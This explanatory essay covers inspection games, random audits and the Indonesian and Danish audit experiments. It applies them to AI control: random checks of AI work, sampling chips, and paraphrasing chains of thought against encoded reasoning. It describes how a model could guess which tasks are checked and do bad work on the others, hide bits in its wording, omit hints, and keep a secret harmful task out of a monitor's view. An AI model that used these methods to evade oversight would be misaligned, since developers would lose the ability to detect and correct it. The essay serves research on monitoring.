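| Inspections | Value to the inspector | Chance of inspecting in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.82 | 9% |
| 3 | −0.48 | 26% |
| 5 | −0.20 | 40% |
| 7 | −0.04 | 48% |

A schedule that the violator knows is worth −1 even with nine inspections, because one period is always safe.

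An inspector usually doesn't know whether someone broke the rule during a period without an inspection. Von Stengel proved that this needn't matter, even if several violations with different rewards are possible. For example, someone might steal nuclear material in stages, with the greatest reward for the theft that completes a bomb. As long as the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake, the best inspection probabilities depend only on how many periods and inspections remain. If getting caught ends the game but brings no further penalty, the inspector should make every possible schedule equally likely, which is ordinary random sampling.

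### Announcing the odds

In Dresher's game, one side's gain is the other side's loss, so announcing the probabilities neither helps nor hurts the inspector. But most inspectors would rather have no violation than catch one, because a violation can do harm even if they catch it. Maschler added this preference to Dresher's game in 1966, and von Stengel extended the analysis.

Suppose that in the game with two periods, the inspector loses ½ if a violation is caught and 1 if it is not. The violator still gains 1 if unseen and loses 1 if caught. Without an announcement, the inspector again inspects in the first period with probability ⅓. The violator breaks the rule in that period with probability ⅔, and the inspector loses ⅔ on average.

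If the inspector can commit publicly to the ⅓ probability, the average loss falls to ⅓. The violator then gains no more by acting in the first period than by waiting, and the inspector can make acting early the worse choice by raising the probability very slightly. The violator therefore waits, and breaks the rule in the second period only if the inspection has already taken place, which happens a third of the time.

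The commitment has to be believable. Once the violator is sure to comply in the first period, the inspector would prefer to save the inspection for the second, and a violator who expected this would violate in the first. Von Stengel suggests deciding when to inspect with a roulette wheel or another device whose odds can be verified. The odds are public, but the violator must not see the result before choosing whether to violate.

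### Many small violations or one large one

If there are many violations, even light checking will probably find one. When an inspector checks a random share f of a large set of outputs and recognizes every bad one, the chance of finding at least one of k bad outputs is about

1 − (1 − f)^k

Checking 50 of 1,000 outputs at random has a 5% chance of finding a bad one if there is only one, and about a 64% chance of finding at least one if there are 20. The same formula gives an attacker's chance of getting past a randomized classifier in k attempts. With inspections, repetition helps the defender, because each further violation is another chance to catch the violator.

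To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad output, the inspector has to check 950 of the 1,000 outputs if one is bad, about 140 if 20 are bad, and about 30 if 100 are bad.

Random audits therefore work well against harm that builds up gradually. With 5% of the work checked, a persistent violator commits an average of 19 violations before being caught. An employer may be able to tolerate 19 padded expense claims. But if a single violation does irreversible harm, it has a 95% chance of going ahead, and finding it afterwards may be of little use.

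Deterrence also works poorly in that case, because someone may value one success enormously or expect it to put them beyond punishment. If the gain from succeeding is 99 times the loss from being caught, the inspector has to check more than 99% of the time to deter them.

A crime that takes many steps is easier to stop. If a thief needs ten thefts to collect enough material for a bomb, and inspectors have a 20% chance of catching each one, the thief completes all ten only 11% of the time.

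### Where to look and how hard to punish

The targets of an audit usually differ in value. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) use the example of a hospital whose employees might look at patients' records without permission. The hospital commits to a probability of auditing each target and to a level of punishment. An employee who knows both then chooses the most rewarding target.

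To see how the hospital should divide its audits, suppose it can check access to only one of two records. A celebrity's record is worth 4 to a dishonest employee and an ordinary patient's is worth 1, but an employee who is caught gets neither and loses 1. If the hospital always checks the celebrity's record, the employee opens the other one and gains 1. If the hospital tosses a fair coin, the employee opens the celebrity's record and gains an average of ½ × 4 − ½ × 1 = 1.5. The employee's best average gain is smallest when the hospital checks the celebrity's record with probability 5/7, which makes the average gain 3/7 for either record.

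If the hospital raises the penalty for getting caught to just over 2, one audit is enough to deter the employee completely. At a penalty of 2, the deterrence thresholds are 4/(4 + 2) = ⅔ and 1/(1 + 2) = ⅓, which add up to exactly one audit. In general, an inspector can deter violations of every target only if the thresholds add up to no more than the number of audits available.

Severe punishment therefore reduces the need for audits, but high fines can also create a climate of fear and make employees less productive. Blocki and colleagues include this harm in their model, so a harsh policy lowers the hospital's payoff even if nobody breaks the rules. The audit policy in their model is public, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle.

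*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) adds the practical constraint that each inspector may be able to check only certain targets. For instance, a manager may audit only direct reports, and a privacy specialist may not be able to judge financial records. If only one specialist can check three of the targets, their audit probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, however many other inspectors are free. If deterrence requires a 40% chance of an audit for each of the three, the total is 120%, so the hospital needs a second specialist.

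Inspectors must also decide how thorough to be. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour about one inspector and two people to inspect. If extra effort brings increasing returns, the inspector should concentrate on one person, chosen at random. If it brings diminishing returns, the inspector should divide the effort between them and does not need to randomize. For example, if one hour of checking finds 10% of violations and two hours find 60%, spending both hours on one randomly chosen person gives each a 30% chance of detection, compared with 10% if the inspector spends an hour on each.

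### Road projects in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested the threat of audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken chose some subdistricts at random and told every study village in them, after it had received funding but before it began building, that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at an open village meeting. He assigned audits by subdistrict because officials in other villages nearby might also start to worry once they heard that auditors were coming.

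To measure the missing money, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken compared the estimated cost of each road with the cost the village had reported. Some material is lost even in honest construction, so the team built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

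In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7% of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit with certainty. The difference of 8.5 percentage points falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.058). When Olken included smaller works built along with the roads, such as culverts and retaining walls, the difference was 9.1 points (p = 0.034). The effect was similar whether or not auditors had already visited during construction, which suggests that the threat of an audit mattered more than any corrections the auditors demanded.

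Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain, perhaps because, as in the formula for imperfect inspections, an audit doesn't always lead to proof or punishment. Auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural. Officials had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers in 38% of villages, and 17% had too few receipts. Such findings are suspicious but don't prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. Audits had the largest effect where the village head faced reelection within two years and so had more to lose. Olken estimated that only 6% of spending was missing in those audited villages.

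The audits may also have shifted some corruption into hiring. Project officials in audited villages gave more jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors didn't examine. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence that one kind of corruption replaced another, although officials might also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well.

The experiment compared a 4% chance of an audit with near certainty. It is good evidence that people steal less when they expect an audit, but it can't show how much of that benefit a 20% or 50% chance of an audit would bring.

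### Tax audits in Denmark

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment on 42,784 Danish taxpayers that tested an intermediate audit probability. The US National Bureau of Economic Research summarizes the experiment in *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*. The researchers randomly divided the taxpayers into two groups. Everyone in one group received an unannounced audit of their 2007 tax return, and nobody in the other group did. The following year, the researchers told randomly selected people from both groups that their next return had a zero, 50% or 100% chance of being audited.

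People who had been audited declared substantially more self-reported income the next year. Kleven and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the audit raised people's estimate of the risk. The letters also led people to report more, and the effect grew with the stated probability of an audit, as deterrence theory predicts.

The Danish experiment shows that people pay attention to the probability of an audit, while the Indonesian experiment shows that a lot of cheating can remain when audits rarely lead to serious penalties.

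### Random checks of AI work

A company that uses an AI model to write code or analyze data may get far more output than its staff can read. An obvious response is to have people check a random sample. The choice of sample matters more in AI control, which treats the model as a possible adversary. Whether such checks deter bad work depends on what the model can learn about the sample, whether reviewers recognize bad work, and what happens when they find it.

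If a model can predict which tasks reviewers will check, it can do good work on those and bad work on the rest. Even unreliable predictions help it. For example, a company might check 10% of its tasks, and its model might classify 80% of the checked tasks and 20% of the others as likely to be checked. Of every 1,000 tasks, the model would classify 740 as unlikely to be checked, and reviewers would check only 20 of those. If it did bad work only on these tasks, the chance of a check on each would be 2.7% instead of 10%. If deterrence requires a 5% chance, the company would have to check about 17% of all tasks.

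Language models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which is a practical concern for any check that relies on specially written test cases. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that AI agents in one evaluation had tried to learn how it was scored. A check on ordinary work can avoid the problem if reviewers draw the sample only after the model has finished, because the tasks then contain no clue about which of them will be checked. As with a randomized classifier, reviewers also have to use a random number generator that the model can't predict or influence.

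Random checks are weaker when reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer recognizes any bad output with probability 50%, checking 5% of the work catches each bad output with probability 2.5%, and the chance of catching at least one of 20 bad outputs falls from 64% to 40%. It is worse if reviewers always miss certain kinds of bad work, such as a subtle statistical error outside their expertise. A model that produced only those kinds would pass every check, no matter how many outputs were checked or how many were bad.

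The consequences of getting caught are harder to define for a model than for a taxpayer. A developer can retrain a model, limit what it may do or withdraw it, but these penalties deter the model only if it takes them into account and prefers to avoid them. If it doesn't, the threshold g/(g + F) has no clear meaning. Random checks may still help the developer detect that something is wrong.

Catching a bad output from an AI can be especially informative because a company may use thousands of copies of the same model. The developer can then correct every copy, whereas catching one employee padding expenses reveals much less about the others. If one output in 1,000 is bad, checking a random 3,000 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the sample will probably miss a model that behaves well until it gets a rare opportunity to do serious harm.

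The threshold may also apply during training, where the developer sets the rewards and penalties. Kolokoltsov and colleagues replace the calculating violator with a large population of people who copy whatever has worked well for others. Training by reward similarly strengthens behavior that scores well on average, whether or not the model thinks about penalties. If an unnoticed shortcut scores one point more than honest work and a detected shortcut scores four points less, shortcuts score worse on average only if the chance of detection is above 20%. If the model can recognize the tasks where detection is likely, training may teach it to take shortcuts on the others.

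### Sampling chips and training records

Random checks could also help governments verify an agreement on AI. Under one proposal, inspectors would examine a random sample of computer chips, or of the records that a developer keeps during training, to look for work that the agreement forbids.

Random sampling is better suited to catching large forbidden training runs than small experiments. If a country has declared 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them in a forbidden training run, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those 1,000. If it uses only ten, the chance is about 3%. Sampling also requires that inspectors be able to tell from a chip or its records what the chip has been used for.

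Dresher's memorandum also raises the problem that the other side may tamper with the population from which the inspector draws the sample. In the AI case, the most direct way to do this would be to leave some chips undeclared. No sample of the declared chips, however large, would include these, so inspectors would need other evidence, such as sales records or electricity use, to check that the declaration was complete.

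Inspectors who rely on training records need to know whether they can trust the data. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats this problem as a game in its own right, since someone hiding a violation can manipulate the data that the inspector examines. It models both data verification and material accountancy, which checks whether reported quantities add up. An inspector of AI training could similarly compare the computation a developer reports with the capacity of its chips. A mismatch would be a reason to look more closely, but false records could also pass this check.

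### When automated review does better

Random sampling saves money when each check is expensive, but an organization that can check everything cheaply may have little reason to sample. In the Danish tax experiment, for example, the evasion rate was between 0.2% and 0.9% for income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, also reported to the tax office. For income that only the taxpayer reported, it was about 37%. Self-reported income was about 5% of the total but accounted for 87% of the evasion that the audits found. Because third parties also reported most income, taxpayers had little opportunity to cheat, and the tax office didn't need to audit everyone.

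Similarly, human reviewers of AI work who recognize 90% of bad outputs but read only 5% of all outputs catch 4.5% of the bad ones. A program that reads everything but recognizes only 30% of bad outputs catches more than six times as many. It may also be fast enough to stop an output before anyone uses it, which is essential if the harm is irreversible. But it still misses 70% of bad outputs, so it is poor protection against a single disastrous act.

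The program's 30% detection rate may not apply equally to every kind of bad output. If the program has a 30% chance of recognizing each bad output, it would almost certainly catch at least one of 20. But it might instead always recognize some kinds and never recognize others, and a model that learned which kinds it misses could then produce them indefinitely. Random human checks that catch 4.5% of bad outputs would still find at least one of 20 about 60% of the time. Automated review is therefore most reliable for violations that developers can describe in advance, and random human review is most useful for finding the ones they didn't expect.

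Automated review also raises false alarms, which take up reviewers' time. If 20 of 100,000 outputs are bad, a program that flags 80% of the bad outputs and 1% of the good ones will flag 1,016 outputs, only 16 of them bad. Even so, the program makes human review much more effective. If people have time to read 500 outputs, reading a random 500 of the flagged outputs gives each bad output a 39% chance of detection, compared with 0.5% for a random 500 of all outputs.

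Many organizations already use software to direct their human auditors in this way, but Blocki and colleagues point out that insiders still commit privacy breaches. If reviewers read only what the software flags, a violation that it passes is as safe for the violator as one committed in a period without an inspection in Dresher's game. If reviewers drew some of the 500 at random from the outputs that the program passed, they could catch violations there too, but they would read fewer of the flagged outputs.

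## Paraphrasing a model's chain of thought

In 1983, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners in separate cells who want to plan an escape. The warden carries their letters but reads every one, and will stop the exchange if a letter mentions an escape or looks like code. The prisoners therefore need letters that look innocent but still convey the plan. Hiding messages in this way is called steganography.

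A warden who only reads the letters has to recognize a hidden message to stop it. But if the warden copies out each letter in different words with the same meaning, any hidden message that depends on the exact wording is lost, even if the warden never suspected anything.

A chain of thought raises a similar problem, except that the same model sends and receives the messages. Everything the model has written so far affects what it writes next. Many of its word choices make no difference to a human reader but could in principle pass information to its later steps. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call this encoded reasoning.

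Lanham and colleagues suggest that such a code could arise without anyone designing it, if training rewards correct answers but penalizes long reasoning or reasoning that the graders dislike. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) showed in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* that a model can at least learn such a code when taught. They trained GPT-3.5 to encode an intermediate step in its wording, and its answers then matched the user's political views 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly.

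The proposed remedy uses a second model as the warden who rewrites. The reasoning model pauses after each passage, the second model paraphrases that passage, and the reasoning model continues from the paraphrase. Paraphrasing only the finished text would be too late, because the reasoning model would already have used any information it had hidden there.

### How much random rewriting removes

Suppose a text has many places where either of two wordings would do. Each choice can carry at most one bit. A rewriter then changes each choice at random with probability p. The channel capacity, which is the greatest rate at which information can be sent reliably through a noisy medium, is

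C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per choice. H(p) measures the uncertainty that the random changes add. If the rewriter changes 40% of the choices, H(p) is 0.971, and about 0.03 bits per choice survive.

| Choices changed | Bits left per choice | Choices needed per hidden bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
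| 40% | 0.029 | 34 |
| 45% | 0.007 | 138 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

Changing 40% of the choices therefore makes a hidden message about 34 times as long, but doesn't stop it. A text with 10,000 such choices could still carry about 290 bits. Repetition recovers the message for the same reason averaging helps an attacker against a randomized image classifier.

The rewriter removes all the information only by changing each choice with a probability of exactly one half, which amounts to a fair coin toss. Higher rates leave more information. A rate of 60% leaves as much as a rate of 40%, and a rewriter who changed every choice would remove none, because the receiver could change them all back.

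### Random wording or standard wording

A rewriter can also make the new wording independent of the old without using chance, by expressing each meaning in one standard form. If the standard form settles every choice of wording, no information in the original wording survives, and the defender has no random numbers to protect.

Random rewriting removes more hidden information than standard rewriting when the rewriter misses some of the wording choices. Suppose it overlooks a random 20% of the choices and leaves them unchanged. If it tosses a fair coin for each of the others, it changes 40% of all choices, and 0.029 bits of hidden information per choice survive. If it puts the others into standard form, about 0.11 bits per choice survive, nearly four times as much, because any nonstandard wording in the output must have come from the original and the receiver can rely on it. After random rewriting,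 the receiver can't tell an overlooked choice from a coin toss.

However, standard wording is easier to check than random wording. A defender can give the rewriter two versions of the same passage and see whether the rewrites are identical. With random wording, the defender would need many rewrites of each version to see whether the original wording still affects which rewrites are likely. The defender can also combine the methods, using standard rules where they are easy to state and random choices elsewhere.

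Both calculations assume that the paraphraser knows which choices are arbitrary. Real language has no fixed list of them, and a change that looks harmless may alter the meaning. A careful paraphraser will therefore keep some of the original wording.

### Watermarks and text length

Research on text watermarks gives some idea of how much wording survives paraphrasing. A watermark makes a language model slightly favor certain words according to a secret rule, so that software with the rule can later recognize text the model wrote. Here the defender wants the hidden signal to survive, and the attacker does the paraphrasing.

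Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) reported in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* that a model trained to paraphrase got text past several kinds of detector, including watermark detectors. But Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* that watermarks could survive paraphrasing by people and machines if the text was long enough. After people had thoroughly reworded a text, the detector needed an average of about 800 tokens to detect the watermark, with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. Length helps because paraphrases tend to keep fragments of the original, and a longer text contains more of them.

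Paraphrasing can greatly increase the amount of text a detector needs to recognize a watermark. Suppose half the words in ordinary text fit the secret rule by chance, compared with 75% in watermarked text. A detector then typically needs about 73 words to recognize the watermark. If paraphrasing lowers the share from 75% to 55%, the detector needs about 1,820 words at the same false alarm rate. This is 25 times as much text because the excess over chance has fallen to a fifth, and the required length grows with the inverse square of that excess.

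Encoded reasoning would usually have to convey much more than a watermark, which only has to show whether a particular model wrote the text. But chains of thought can run to many thousands of words, which leaves a lot of room for a weak signal. A test on short passages can therefore make a paraphraser look better than it is.

### Three bits per kilobyte

Roger and Greenblatt measured how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. They had a language model answer a question while hiding random bits in the answer. A second model paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the bits. They used 256 open-ended requests and 254 algebra problems, and had GPT-4 judge the quality of the answers before and after paraphrasing.

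Some of the hiding methods got several bits into an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After GPT-3.5 paraphrased the answers, almost every method conveyed less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the methods that damaged the answers most got more than one bit through. For comparison, Llama 2's choices of words and content amounted to about 783 bits per answer to the open-ended requests.

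A model that can hide 3 bits per kilobyte needs about 3.3 kilobytes, or some 550 words, to store a number from 0 to 999. It would reason very slowly if it had to hide its intermediate results this way. Still, a 10,000-word chain of thought is about 60 kilobytes and could hold around 180 hidden bits.

The average can also conceal occasional large leaks. Roger and Greenblatt estimated capacity from the share f of messages that arrived without any errors. For a long message of n bits, their formula is very close to

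C ≈ f · n − H(f)

Some of the messages were 30 bits long. If 8% of such messages arrived intact and the rest were useless, the formula would give 2 bits per answer, the same as for a method that delivered 2 bits every time. Steady delivery is more useful for ordinary reasoning, but an occasional complete message might be enough for someone who needs to succeed only once.

The result also depended on the order of training. Roger and Greenblatt assumed that the developer would finish training the main model before training the paraphraser. In the terms of matching pennies, the model has to commit before the defender chooses. They therefore excluded hiding methods that exploited a particular paraphraser's mistakes, because further training of the paraphraser could correct them. They did not train such a paraphraser themselves.

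They also assumed that the paraphraser was a weaker model that the developer could trust, because a paraphraser as capable as the main model might recognize the hidden information and preserve it. In most of the tests, GPT-4 hid the information and GPT-3.5 paraphrased the text. Their conclusion also assumes that the developer penalizes answers that look abnormal, since a paraphraser may not handle strange text properly.

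In other respects, the test favored the side hiding information. The researchers wrote programs that could call language models as often as needed, and the encoder and decoder could agree on a method in advance, whereas a model would have to discover its own method during training. But Roger and Greenblatt warn that advanced models may find methods human researchers would not think of. Their figure is best read as a 2023 measurement of methods designed by people and models of that time, not as a limit on what current models could hide.

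In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) object that some hidden signals survive mild rewriting, and that stronger rewriting can remove useful reasoning along with the signals.

### What paraphrasing costs

The quality lost to paraphrasing depends on the task. In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, GPT-3.5's paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage on algebra problems. They also scored higher than reasoning GPT-3.5 wrote itself with GPT-4's final answer as a hint, so the paraphrases preserved GPT-4's insights. On open-ended requests, paraphrasing lowered the scores by 8%. It would harm a poem more, because the exact wording matters.

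Computer code is difficult to paraphrase for a different reason. A weak paraphraser may not understand a program well enough to know which parts it can change safely, so it may leave hidden information in place or break the program. This problem grows with the gap in ability between the best model and the best one that developers trust not to hide anything.

At October 2023 prices, paraphrasing all of GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5 would have added only about 5% to the cost, but users would have waited about 50% longer, because GPT-3.5 was only twice as fast as GPT-4 and the two models could not run at the same time.

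Interrupting a model can also disturb its reasoning. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (Roger, 2025) reports an informal experiment with a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on math problems by 7%. A drop in accuracy when a paraphraser intervenes may therefore come from the unfamiliar format rather than the loss of hidden information.

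A reader of Roger's post suggested training the model with the paraphraser in place, so that it gets used to the interruptions. This might restore the lost accuracy, but it would give up the advantage of moving last, because training rewards whatever improves the answers, including any hidden signal that gets past that paraphraser. The developer could switch to a different paraphraser after training, but the model might have to get used to that one too.

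### Testing whether wording matters

Paraphrasing can also test whether a model's accuracy depends on information in its wording. If it does, accuracy should fall when someone changes the wording but keeps the meaning. A developer can run this test occasionally on a sample of problems, without paraphrasing everything the model writes for its users.

Lanham and colleagues tested paraphrasing on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Another model reworded the beginning of each chain of thought, and the original model continued from there and answered. They did not show the paraphraser the question, so that nothing would prompt it to improve the reasoning. They also did not paraphrase the ending, because the model usually stated its answer there and a paraphrase would have preserved that answer. Accuracy stayed very close to the original on almost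 all the tasks.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the tasks hardly needed written reasoning. The chain of thought raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on algebra problems, but changed it by less than 5 percentage points on each of the other seven tasks, and lowered it on one of them. Paraphrasing had little benefit to remove on those seven, so most of the evidence comes from the algebra problems.

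Roger tested a model that depends much more on its reasoning. To avoid distracting it with altered text, he trained new versions of the model instead of interrupting it:

1. He collected 10,000 chains of thought from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all leading to correct answers to math problems.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased them. It followed rules for a standard style but also chose its words partly at random, so the method combined standard and random rewriting.
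3. He took the base model, which had not yet learned to reason this way, and trained one copy on the original texts and another on the paraphrases.
4. Both copies then solved new math problems, writing out their own reasoning without any interference.

The copy trained on the originals and the copy trained on the paraphrases had very similar accuracy, which suggests that the originals contained no useful code that the paraphrases lacked. Copies trained to answer with no reasoning did poorly, as did copies trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, so the benefit came from the content of the reasoning rather than the extra length.

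The result depends on how much of a hidden code the paraphraser would have destroyed, and Roger made a rough estimate. He would be very surprised if it had broken less than a fifth of any link between wording and meaning. If it broke a fifth, destroying the whole link might lower performance by five times the small difference he measured, or about 7 percentage points. Written reasoning raised performance by more than 50 points, so most of it must have been readable. A difference of 5 points in a future model would worry him a lot. Five times that is 25 points, or about half the benefit of the reasoning.

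Multiplying by five assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the damage. Channel capacity gives a reason to doubt this, because a repeated message can survive a good deal of noise without loss. A code with enough repetition might survive a partial paraphrase with no drop in accuracy. The test is therefore better at ruling out fragile codes than robust ones.

A paraphrase can also be reversible. If the paraphraser always replaced one style with another, the copy trained on its output could learn the code in its new form. Roger relied on random word choices and a standard style to prevent this, but acknowledged that it was unclear how much of the original pattern these removed.

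### Tests on recent Claude models

Anthropic used Roger's method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 and described the results in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrase 11,000 chains of thought on math problems from an intermediate version of Opus 4.6. New instructions made Sonnet 4 copy long passages less often than the earlier paraphraser had. The researchers then trained copies of the Opus 4.6 base model on either the originals or the paraphrases. The two versions scored very similarly on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

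Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information that Opus 4.6 uses in its reasoning on math. But the exam has only 30 problems. Even with 16 attempts at each, chance could produce a difference of a few points, not far below the 5 points that would worry Roger.

The company repeated the test on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with 9,000 chains of thought and an internal set of math problems. The scores were again very similar. Both tests used reasoning from versions saved before training ended. Anthropic expects the final models to give similar results, because most of training was already complete and any encoded reasoning would probably develop gradually.

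All of these distillation tests use math, which is convenient because answers are easy to check and written reasoning helps a lot. It is unclear whether a model would have any reason to hide its reasoning there. Training on math rewards anything that raises accuracy, so a model could benefit from an efficient private code. But if training doesn't penalize long or unwelcome reasoning, the model can just as well write its steps in plain language. A model might behave differently on tasks where graders punish certain thoughts.

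For this reason, Anthropic tries not to let rewards during this stage of training depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. A technical error caused this precaution to fail in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training episodes. All of these episodes involved requests for long reports on topics related to misuse, and a model might more plausibly learn to hide something from such requests than from math problems.

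### Whether models notice the changes

A model that noticed someone had altered its reasoning might conclude that it was being tested and behave differently. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) could detect such changes. They changed half of the chains of thought and asked the models which ones had changed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

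The models did only slightly better than chance, even though they had been warned that changes were possible. In early experiments without the warning, they did no better than chance. They often failed to notice drastic changes. When the researchers deleted the second half of a chain of thought, most results on two of the three sets of questions were not significantly better than guessing. When they paraphrased the first half and let the model continue, its accuracy was typically close to chance too.

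Napa and colleagues also told the models that one step had changed and asked them to find it. The models identified a paraphrased step only a few percent of the time. They found an irrelevant inserted step much more often, between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, probably because it had nothing to do with the problem. They were about as good at spotting changes in another model's reasoning as in their own, so they seemed to be looking for oddities in general rather than comparing the text with their own style.

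These results are reassuring, especially about paraphrasing, which was among the hardest changes for models to locate. But the researchers could not test the leading closed models, because their developers don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning. Further training might also make models better at detecting changes. And Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost accuracy when only the format changed, which suggests that a model can react to a change without reporting it.

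### Reasoning that a model never writes down

A paraphraser can change only the text it receives, but a language model also does a lot of computation internally for each word it produces. If the decisive step happens internally, paraphrasing the chain of thought neither blocks nor reveals it. Accuracy would then stay the same after paraphrasing, just as it would if the chain of thought accurately described the model's reasoning.

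Lanham and colleagues found signs that a model's written reasoning sometimes has little effect on its answer. They cut chains of thought short and asked the model to answer at once. On three of the eight tasks, the full chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% for algebra. Where reasoning rarely changes the answer, the model may be justifying one it has effectively already reached. More capable models can also do more without writing it down. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion.

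This silent reasoning has limits. Replacing the chain of thought with rows of dots gave no benefit in the 2023 tests, and counting to 3,000 did not make up for missing reasoning in Roger's tests. Hard math seems to require written steps, at least for those models. But a harmful decision, such as choosing to do poor work on a task, may take much less reasoning than solving a competition problem.

Models also leave out facts that they have clearly used. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Paraphrasing the other 75% of Claude's explanations would have changed their wording, but they would still have left out the hint.

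The system card that reports the paraphrasing test on Opus 4.6 also includes a less reassuring result. Anthropic instructed models to carry out a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one while another model monitored them. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time. Anthropic suggests that the newer model was better either at avoiding the subject or at mentioning it in ways that looked less suspicious.

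Later models may be even harder to monitor. Anthropic describes the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon. This could also make paraphrasing harder, since a weaker model has to understand the text before it can safely reword it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the best models the company has tested at controlling what their reasoning text contains, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A model with that ability would have little need to hide incriminating thoughts in code, because it could leave them out.
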